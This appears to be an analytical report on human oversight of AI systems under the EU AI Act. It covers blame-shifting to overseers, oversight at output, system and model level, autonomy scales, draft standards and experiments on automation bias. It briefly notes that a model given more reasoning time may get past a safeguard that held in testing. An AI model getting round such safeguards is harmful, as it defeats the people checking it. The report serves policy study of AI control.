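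### The overseer who absorbs the blame

M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers in a crash, whereas this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green, who cites her work, gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, two of whom faced discipline. Green thinks the leaders and companies that had introduced a poorly tested system were more responsible. He adds that oversight policies would shift blame downwards even if the overseers did their work well.

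In partial reply, Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A purely nominal overseer therefore does not deserve the blame. Several people can share responsibility, so a retailer that set impossible quotas could be responsible alongside its recruiter.

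This reply identifies who deserves blame, but an employer can still blame someone else. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account as a model for legal liability. The Act gives somewhat firmer protection, because Article 26 makes the retailer responsible for its overseers' training, authority and support. The retailer could still discipline the recruiter under its own staff rules, much as the Detroit police did.

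Clear roles can help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what revealed a risk that responsibility would blur between two appointed overseers. Personal accountability, however, has mixed effects. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but they may let a bad output stand if they must write a report after each override. An employer could reduce that pressure by occasionally asking staff for reasons when they accept an output, too.

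### A reviewer with authority but no time

Even with good training and full authority to override the tool, the recruiter would have only 96 seconds for each assessment if there were 300 to review in an eight-hour day without breaks. A note on Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) raises the same difficulty with Google's spam protection for Gmail, where human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

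On paper, the recruiter has every power that Article 14(4) describes. Sterz and colleagues would still find her epistemic access too weak, because she cannot read the applications behind the assessments. If the tool sends its rejections before she can get to them, she also lacks causal power. They suggest selecting a smaller set of outputs for review, which helps only if that set includes the bad outputs.

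Under the standard of Gaube and colleagues, the schedule does not determine whether the recruiter's oversight is effective. If she catches the most harmful mistakes in 96 seconds, her work has some effect, and the retailer could measure it. Baum and Laux would first ask whether the tool waits for her approval. If it does, her approval is a required step but does not make her an overseer. If it does not, she can switch the tool off but can hardly monitor anything consciously.

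The retailer justified buying the tool by promising human review, so Green would expect it to have shown, before using the tool, that review at this speed works. Hiring a second recruiter might satisfy Sterz, but Green would still want evidence that the two recruiters improve the decisions.

Sterz's test is the most useful here because it identifies what is missing, and the retailer can supply it. It also fits Article 26, since "support" for an overseer must include enough time to do the work. The retailer should then judge from the results whether the extra time was enough. If two recruiters with five minutes per application still miss the serious mistakes, the retailer should not keep the tool just because its oversight meets the conditions on paper.

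### A single output, a system and a model

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as reducing risk when people use an AI system "for a specific task". A general-purpose model has no specific task, so it helps to separate three things people might oversee: a single output, such as an assessment of one applicant; a deployed system, such as the retailer's recruitment tool; and the model across all its uses, in that tool and thousands of other products.

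| What people oversee | Who is best placed | What they can do | What they tend to lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single output | The recruiter or another user | Disregard or correct it | Time, and knowledge of how the model fails |
| A deployed system | The software company and the retailer | Change its settings and instructions, or suspend it | A complete view of the system, and control over the model |
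| The model across all its uses | The laboratory, with the AI Office checking | Retrain, restrict or withdraw it | Knowledge of each use, and in the laboratory's case freedom from commercial pressure |

For a single output, only someone close to the decision can meet all four conditions. The recruiter can open the application and move the applicant up the list. No one at the laboratory could do this for every answer its model gives. Outside high-risk systems, the only possible overseer is often the person who asked the question, who may have asked because they did not know the answer.

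A deployed system needs people who compare many cases, because that is the only way to spot a consistent bias. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of individual outputs. The retailer knows whom it hired, and the software company can compare customers and change the tool's instructions, but neither can retrain the laboratory's model. Together they may meet conditions that neither meets alone. Sterz's definition applies to a single overseer and does not cover how to combine the knowledge of a person in one company with the power of a person in another. The written agreement under Article 25(4) therefore matters for effectiveness, because it can oblige the companies to share what they know and act on each other's warnings.

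Only the laboratory has much causal power over the model as a whole, but that power is imprecise, since withdrawing the model stops every product built on it. Gaube and colleagues list cost and the risk of disruption among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and by those criteria withdrawal is a realistic option only for grave faults. Retraining is more precise but slower, and it may introduce new errors elsewhere. The laboratory's knowledge is also uneven, since it may see millions of requests on its servers without learning what happened to the people they concerned.

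Commercial pressure makes fitting intentions the weakest condition at this level. An engineer who wants to delay a release may answer to managers who want to sell the model. The AI Office has no stake in sales and can demand corrections, which Gaube and colleagues would call compliance oversight. But it depends on documents and tests that come largely from the laboratory, and it does not watch the model in operation. The laboratory and the Office compensate for each other's weaknesses only if the Office learns of a problem in time to act.

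The laboratory is best placed to oversee its model when only its own staff use it, and worst placed after an open release. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be able to change or halt the running process, so by their criterion the laboratory does not oversee downloaded copies at all, however closely it follows reports of what they do.

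## How oversight is scaled to risk, autonomy and context

The Act has two rules for how much oversight is enough. Article 14(3) applies to a high-risk system in a particular use, and requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Article 56(2)(d), on codes of practice for general-purpose models, covers a model across all its uses. It requires the management of systemic risks to be proportionate to those risks, taking account of their severity and probability.

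### What "commensurate" and "proportionate" require

In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* interprets "commensurate" as requiring proportionality. The European Commission uses "proportional" in its non-binding summary of Article 14, and Article 14(4) uses "proportionate" for the five abilities that overseers need. On this reading, a provider must do more for a riskier system and may do less for a safer one.

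Article 14(1) requires effective oversight of every high-risk system, whatever its degree of risk. Proportionality therefore affects the form and intensity of oversight, but does not allow a provider to omit it. If a recruitment tool only sorts applications that a recruiter will read anyway, a clear warning about its weaknesses and a way to change the order may be enough. If it also sends rejections, the provider needs to build in a way to hold them back.

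Recital 73 supports this flexible reading. It calls for two features only "where appropriate": built-in limits that the system cannot override, and guidance that helps overseers decide when to intervene. *In Principle* infers that the legislature did not want to require every provider of a high-risk system to include them.

For models, proportionality concerns how much effort a provider puts into assessing and mitigating systemic risk. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the assessment should consider the computing resources available when the model runs, as well as the model itself, because these resources can affect how well the mitigations work. A model given ten times as long to reason may get past a safeguard that stopped it in testing.

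The two rules can lead to different obligations for the same product. If a model with systemic risk is used only to draft advertisements, its provider still has all the duties of Article 55, but the company that publishes the advertisements does not have to appoint anyone to oversee it.

This division is mostly sensible. The laboratory cannot limit its safety work to advertising, because other customers using the same weights might attempt a cyberattack, and the advertising company would not reduce that risk by reviewing its own advertisements.

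### Who sets the level

Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system reaches the market. In its non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), instead lets the deployer determine the system's level of autonomy for its own use, and expects the provider to build the mechanisms for each level.

The two positions are compatible if the provider sets an upper limit on autonomy and the deployer chooses a level within it. A retailer could then require approval of every rejection, even if the tool can send rejections automatically, but could not switch off an approval step that the provider's instructions require.

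The better reading of the Act is that deployers must have the system overseen, although no provision says so expressly. Article 26 specifies what kind of people should carry out oversight, but not that deployers must have it carried out. In Principle calls this an essential defect of the Act but rejects the argument that deployers therefore need not oversee the system at all. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures, and some must also explain in a fundamental-rights impact assessment how they apply them. Article 14 would also achieve little if a customer could buy a system with excellent controls and leave them unattended.

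### Risk: how bad and how reversible

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure that can lead to such harm.

An organisation planning oversight also needs to know whether it can undo the harm. A person can correct a reversible mistake afterwards, but must prevent an irreversible one. Because a high-risk system's effect on someone's rights may be hard to reverse, AESIA recommends that a person should usually validate each action. It does not particularly recommend letting such a system act first and having a person review the action later.

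In one of AESIA's examples, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose proposed by a smart insulin pump. In another, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official can examine each case because nothing has to happen immediately. Case-by-case review suits the aid system, but it works for the pump only if doses are infrequent. A pump that adjusted the dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each patient. The danger would be just as great, but the doctor would have to set limits in advance and respond to alarms instead.

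AESIA's guide states that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding its checks and governance must be. A provider that cannot give people time to intervene should therefore have to produce stronger evidence that the system rarely needs intervention.

### Autonomy: how much happens between approvals

An organisation can measure autonomy by counting the steps a system takes between human approvals. It also needs to describe what people can do during those steps, and several researchers have proposed scales for this.

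*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It sets out five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests actions and waits | The plan and every decision |
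| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | Can approve or reject those actions |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions itself | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

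Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for agents that companies build for internal use, and traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulation and industry practice can be based on such a scale. The AI Act refers to a "level of autonomy" but contains no scale.

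Organisations that use an autonomy scale should name it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares published scales, including one by Morris and colleagues that describes the AI's role instead of the user's. Their level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and their level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. "Level 2 autonomy" in a contract could therefore mean two different things.

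The scales also differ on what drives autonomy. Morris and colleagues link higher levels to more capable AI, while Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A provider can therefore satisfy Article 14(3) by reducing a system's autonomy as well as by adding overseers, and it cannot argue that a powerful model has to run unattended.

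Level 5 fits poorly with Article 14. An off-switch lets a person interrupt the system, but overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They could disregard a report written by a level 5 agent but not reverse a rejection email it had already sent.

An agent's autonomy level does not show how much damage it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but few ways to act. An agent that has access to many tools but asks for feedback before using them has less autonomy, yet it can do far more. An organisation should therefore record both the number of steps an agent takes between approvals and the most harm that any one of those steps could cause.

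### How an outsider could check the level

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database.

They also sketch a test in which an evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without human help. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds human approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

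The test would give the same low level to an agent that needs help because its developer made it wait for approval and to one that needs help because it is bad at the task. The second agent might keep making mistakes if nobody helped it, so a regulator applying Article 14 would need to test directly whether an agent stops where it should.

### Context: who is affected and how fast

Context includes who the system affects, whether they can notice a mistake and object, and how many cases pass before anyone can respond. An organisation can roughly estimate the number of cases by multiplying how many the system handles per hour by the hours it takes someone to stop it. If a tool sends 200 rejections an hour and the recruiter checks it every eight hours, it can send 1,600 before she sees a problem. If 5% are wrong, 80 people are wrongly rejected. Checking every hour or slowing the tool to 25 rejections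 an hour would reduce that to 10.

People affected by an AI system's mistakes may be poorly placed to notice them. A company that receives a bad draft can read it and complain, but a rejected applicant usually sees neither the ranking nor the other applications. The people overseeing the system inside the organisation then have to find the mistakes themselves, because nobody outside will report them.

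### The draft European standard

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3:2026, now exists for choosing oversight measures. According to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

Human oversight only recently became the sole subject of a separate document. In December 2025, AESIA still described it as part of a draft that also covered logging and transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists a project on transparency and human oversight that ISS approved in March 2026. DIN published the English draft in Germany on 7 August, under a title that mentions only human oversight, and took public comments until 7 October. Because it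 is still a draft, it gives providers no presumption of conformity.

The full draft costs about €105, but its table of contents is free. The entries under risk management cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", selecting and documenting measures, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The table then lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover overloaded overseers, limits on the risk that remains when the deployer carries out a measure, and tests for automation bias.

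These headings show that the draft covers reaction time and the choice of measures, but they don't show how a provider should choose between the three categories or how short a reaction time makes human intervention infeasible. No category title mentions approving each output beforehand. The contents mention preventing the use of unreviewed outputs only for remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) already requires two people to check a match. If the text matches its headings, it will put less emphasis on prior approval than AESIA's guide does.

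A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers similar topics to the European draft. It offers organisations of all types guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems.

### One model in three uses

Suppose three companies build products on a laboratory's model that has systemic risk. One product drafts advertisements, another ranks job applicants, and the third helps run an electricity grid. The laboratory has the same duties under Article 55 in each case, but the oversight of each product differs.

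| | Advertisements | Job applicants | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal class | Not high-risk, though transparency duties may apply | High-risk, as an employment use in Annex III | High-risk, as a safety component of critical infrastructure in Annex III |
| Suitable form of oversight | Review of samples, and approval of sensitive claims | Human decision on each rejection, and regular comparison of many cases | Operator approval of each major action, with continuous monitoring |
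| Who provides it | The advertiser, by choice | The software company through the design, and the retailer through its recruiters | The software company through the design, and the grid operator through its control room |
| What people must be able to stop | Publication of an advertisement or a whole campaign | Rejections that are waiting to go out, and use of the tool | The product's influence on the grid, without stopping the grid |
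| What would show that it works | Few false claims in published samples, and fast withdrawal | Recruiters find planted errors, and comparisons reveal unfair patterns | Operators detect staged faults and take over in time |

#### Advertisements

The advertising tool can have considerable autonomy. It might write 500 versions of an advertisement and publish most of them, asking for approval only when one makes a claim about health or price, which is level 4 in Feng's terms. The advertiser can withdraw a bad advertisement and publish a correction, although some customers may already have acted on the original. Article 14 does not apply, so the advertiser's incentive for oversight comes from its reputation and from other law, such as the rules on misleading advertising.

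A small change to the product could alter its risk class. Annex III gives placing targeted job advertisements as an example of a recruitment use. A tool that only improves the wording of a vacancy notice is probably not high-risk, but it could be if it also selects who will see the notice, since it may then exclude suitable people before they can apply.

#### Job applicants

The ranking tool is high-risk even though a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether other uses in the same personnel department are high-risk depends on how much is at stake for the worker. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that assigning shifts to people with the best punctuality records would count as a high-risk use, whereas allocating office space or lunch times would not.

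The retailer needs two levels of oversight for the ranking itself. A recruiter should review each rejection before it goes out, because an applicant may lose the job for good. Someone else should compare hundreds of results to find unfair patterns.

The retailer can test its recruiters with what AESIA calls a "forced error" mode, which makes the tool produce some wrong outputs. Suppose the retailer plants 20 unjustified rejections among 400 test cases and the recruiters find 17. It then has a measure of their performance and can examine the three they missed. AESIA would allow this mode only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could harm a real applicant.

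Checking only that a control exists would produce much weaker evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them. For human oversight, it lists process checks, such as confirming that a person can override the system and that the system keeps reliable logs, but no empirical tests like the stress tests and simulated attacks it includes for robustness. An auditor who followed the list could approve a tool with a working override button without checking whether recruiters know when to use it.

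#### The electricity grid

The grid product monitors measurements and recommends when to redistribute load or disconnect a line. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a similar system as high-risk because it detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. Under the same draft, a system that forecasts energy demand is not high-risk, provided the core safety functions are handled separately. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this high-risk category as a "narrow gateway".

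The boundary is not easy to apply. In the Commission's view, a robot that patrols a heating plant has no safety function, because it can detect problems but cannot prevent or correct them. The anomaly detector also only detects problems. The difference seems to be that operators rely on the detector's output when they make critical decisions.

The grid product should have the least autonomy of the three, because a wrong action could cut power to a hospital. Operators would approve each major action, which puts the product at level 1. This works only when they have time. If the grid needs a response within two seconds and an operator takes thirty to understand the alarm, conventional protective equipment should handle the event, and the product should not be able to block that equipment.

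Stopping the product safely means returning to conventional control without interrupting the electricity supply, so the operator needs enough staff who can still run the grid without the product. It can test them in a simulator by introducing a plausible but wrong recommendation, then cutting off access to the model during a fault. The operator should record how many problems the staff detected and whether they took over within the time available.

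### No numerical thresholds

Article 14 does not specify how many steps a system may take without approval or how many errors an overseer may miss. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels either. Two companies could therefore sell similar recruitment tools, with one accepting a wrongful rejection in every 100 applications and the other one in 1,000.

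Limits for particular uses would make more sense than a single limit for all systems, since 1% means something different for advertisements than for disconnected power lines. Until authorities or standards provide such limits, a provider should at least state its own before testing, as signatories of the Code of Practice must do for systemic risks.

### The cost of caution

Closer oversight takes time. *In Principle* expects that proper human awareness of what systems are doing will slow many of them and may stop some. At the retailer, spending five minutes on each of 3,000 applications would take one recruiter 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

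Reviewing a random tenth of the 3,000 applications would take 25 hours. Suppose the tool made a serious mistake on 30 of them and recruiters recognise every mistake they see. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake, so it would be a good way to discover that the tool has a problem. But it would include only three on average, leaving 27 applicants without a remedy unless the retailer reviewed the rest. Sampling is therefore much better for checking a system than for protecting each person it affects.

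Article 14(3) does not list cost among the factors that determine oversight. A provider might argue that the word "proportionate" in Article 14(4) covers cost, but expense alone is a weak reason to omit a measure that the risk requires. A better argument is that the measure makes decisions worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when information is so complex that a user's intervention introduces errors. A provider making this argument should have to prove it by comparing results with and without human intervention.

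### Risk that adds up across low-risk uses

A rule that applies to each use separately can miss harm that is spread over thousands of uses. Suppose 10,000 companies each publish 5,000 advertisements a year with the same model, and one advertisement in 100,000 contains a seriously misleading health claim. Together they would publish 500 such claims a year, but only about one company in twenty would publish any, so each company could reasonably conclude that its oversight is adequate.

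The errors may also be related. If the laboratory introduces a fault when it updates the model, the fault can appear in every product at once, and one advertiser's careful review will not protect another's customers. The laboratory is best placed to notice such a fault, provided it can see how its customers use the model and they report what went wrong.

Article 55 would require the laboratory to act if the combined harm amounted to a systemic risk. Five hundred misleading advertisements probably would not amount to one, because their impact on the EU market is too small. If the model is not classed as having systemic risk, the laboratory does not have to make that assessment.

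National authorities have a partial remedy. *In Principle* points out that their power to order the withdrawal of a dangerous, non-compliant AI system is not expressly limited to high-risk systems. But an authority would first have to trace complaints about different companies' products to the same model, and the advertisers have no general duty under the Act to report such complaints.

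## How well people catch errors in AI output

Article 14 assumes that a competent person can notice a bad output and correct it. In his survey of oversight policies, Green argues that people cannot do this reliably. Researchers can test his claim by giving some people AI advice with deliberate errors and comparing their results with those of people given sound advice or none. In most such experiments, people catch some of the errors and miss many.

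*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. A recruiter makes an error of commission if she rejects a suitable applicant whom the tool ranked too low, and an error of omission if she misses a qualification that the tool left out of its summary. Experiments with planted errors mainly measure errors of commission.

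### Older results from single-purpose tools

Most experiments from before 2025 used tools with one task, and some used simulated AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

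Bauer cites a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Other professionals have done better. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in the field in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child-welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm.

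*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores as a fraction of the typical spread in individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

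The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

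Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow from this loss, which is relative to the AI working alone. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI was the better of the two (g = 0.74). An average score counts every mistake equally, whereas Article 14 is about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who slightly lowers a system's accuracy but stops its most dangerous mistakes could still be worth having, and the pooled scores cannot show whether that happened.

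### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the recruitment example. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

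About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those working without AI tended to favour women, those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The system's bias therefore affected the results despite a warning and a human decision on every case.

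Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode the fair AI to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own.

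The advice had only a weak influence on each choice, but over thousands of choices this was enough to reverse the gender gap. A retailer's recruiters could therefore override the tool constantly and still pass on its bias, so a high number of overrides is poor evidence of good oversight. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the tool.

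HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice more closely. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI, and their choices mirrored its racial bias. The difference may be because four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base their choice on.

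### Doctors with advice from a language model

The best recent evidence on language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

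Physicians offered flawed ChatGPT advice on three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered sound advice scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the entire loss came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 28 points on those cases. Across all six, the first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the flawed-advice group and 90.5% of the time in the other. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group avoided errors because they did not consult it.

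The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that in a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, participants were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than they were unaided.

### Experts who check an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts caught errors planted in the output of a language-model system that assesses teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for errors of two points on the rating scale to 41% for three points and 55% for four.

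The experts rarely changed their ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they recognised its output was wrong. The catch rate therefore measures how often they noticed an error, which is only the first half of what Article 14 calls for.

### Lawyers, programmers and officials

There is much less experimental evidence for other professions. For lawyers, the main evidence is from the courts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year despite court sanctions. An invented case is easier to check than most AI errors, because the checker only has to find out whether the case exists. But some of the filers had no lawyer, and not everyone can afford a commercial legal database. These figures cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations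 people removed before filing.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) compared statistical programming code from ChatGPT Codex 5.2 with human submissions. On one measure of error, the standard deviation was 0.029 for the human results and in the billions for the model's, or 709 without the model's two largest outliers. A programmer would probably notice a result wrong by a factor of a million, but the same coding mistake might also produce a believable number. The paper does not establish how reliably people would catch such errors.

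A randomised experiment in Los Angeles tested caseworkers from nonprofit organisations, who advise people as many officials do. They answered 49% of difficult questions correctly without help, and about 76% with suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. They would have done much better by accepting every suggestion, so they must have rejected or overlooked a lot of correct advice. Overseers who reject correct outputs are also a problem, especially when errors are rare.

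### Why fluent text, rare errors and time pressure matter

People often take good writing as a sign of good thinking, so a language model's fluency can hide its errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote judgments for a Polish legal examination and sometimes cited statutes that did not exist. Even the expert jury thought the judgments looked legally valid at first glance. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and clumsy wording.

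Rare errors make careful reading seem pointless. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military that attributes automation bias to how people divide their attention. If 99 of 100 outputs are sound, a recruiter who reads each one closely almost never finds an error, and the reading takes time from her other work. Reviewers also miss errors in text written by people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

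None of these trials varied the time limit, so the evidence on time pressure is indirect. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and flawed advice still misled them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes an earlier trial without planted errors, in which 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. A deadline makes output harder to verify because the reviewer may not have time to open the original document.

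### Reviewing 10,000 outputs

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are faulty. A reviewer catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. She finds 70 faults, misses 30 and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 12% of her 565 flags are correct. At two minutes per output, the review takes about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

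The table repeats the calculation with 40% detection and then with the rates from *EduPanel*.

| Faults caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 70 | 30 | 495 | 12% |
| 40% | 5% | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7% |
| 44% | 10% | 44 | 56 | 990 | 4% |

The reviewer works the same total hours whatever her detection rate, so she spends more time per fault found when she catches fewer. At a 70% detection rate, she works almost five hours for each fault she finds, and at 40% more than eight.

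False alarms are common mainly because faults are rare. If half the outputs were faulty, as in the flawed arm of the physicians' trial, the same reviewer, who detects 70% of faults, would be right in 93% of her flags. If only 1% are faulty, about seven of every eight flags will be wrong. Her manager may then tell her to flag less, and if she demands stronger evidence before flagging an output, she will probably miss more faults.

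A false alarm wastes only time if it leads to a second, more careful look, but the reviewer may turn a good result into a bad one if she replaces the output with her own decision.

### Training and explanations

Training alone is not enough to protect reviewers from AI errors. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial did not measure how much the training helped, because both groups had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 participants had training in AI. A useful test would compare trained and untrained reviewers on the same planted errors.

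Explanations don't reliably help people catch AI errors. In the meta-analysis, neither an explanation nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI showed how much an applicant's gender and nationality affected the grade, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. If so, an explanation that cites lines from the job application should help a recruiter more than a general argument for the ranking, which may only make the ranking more persuasive.

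Feedback may determine whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

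This is a promising explanation for some of the poor results, because people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong. But the evidence is correlational, since none of the studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, where participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after explanations and several rounds of practice. Berger and colleagues add that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. In recruitment it is often missing, because the retailer may find out how well the people it hired perform, but never how those it rejected would have performed.

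### Planted cases, independent judgement and second reviewers

Planted test cases could supply some of the missing feedback, because the retailer knows the right answer to each one. They clearly work for measuring how well reviewers detect errors, and most of the evidence on detection comes from them. None of these trials tested whether planting cases regularly makes reviewers more vigilant in their ordinary work. It might, if reviewers get the results soon afterwards and cannot tell the planted cases from real ones.

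Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance but gives no figure for the effect. Recruiters save little time with the tool if they must first assess every application themselves, so the retailer could limit the method to a random sample and to the rejections with the most serious consequences.

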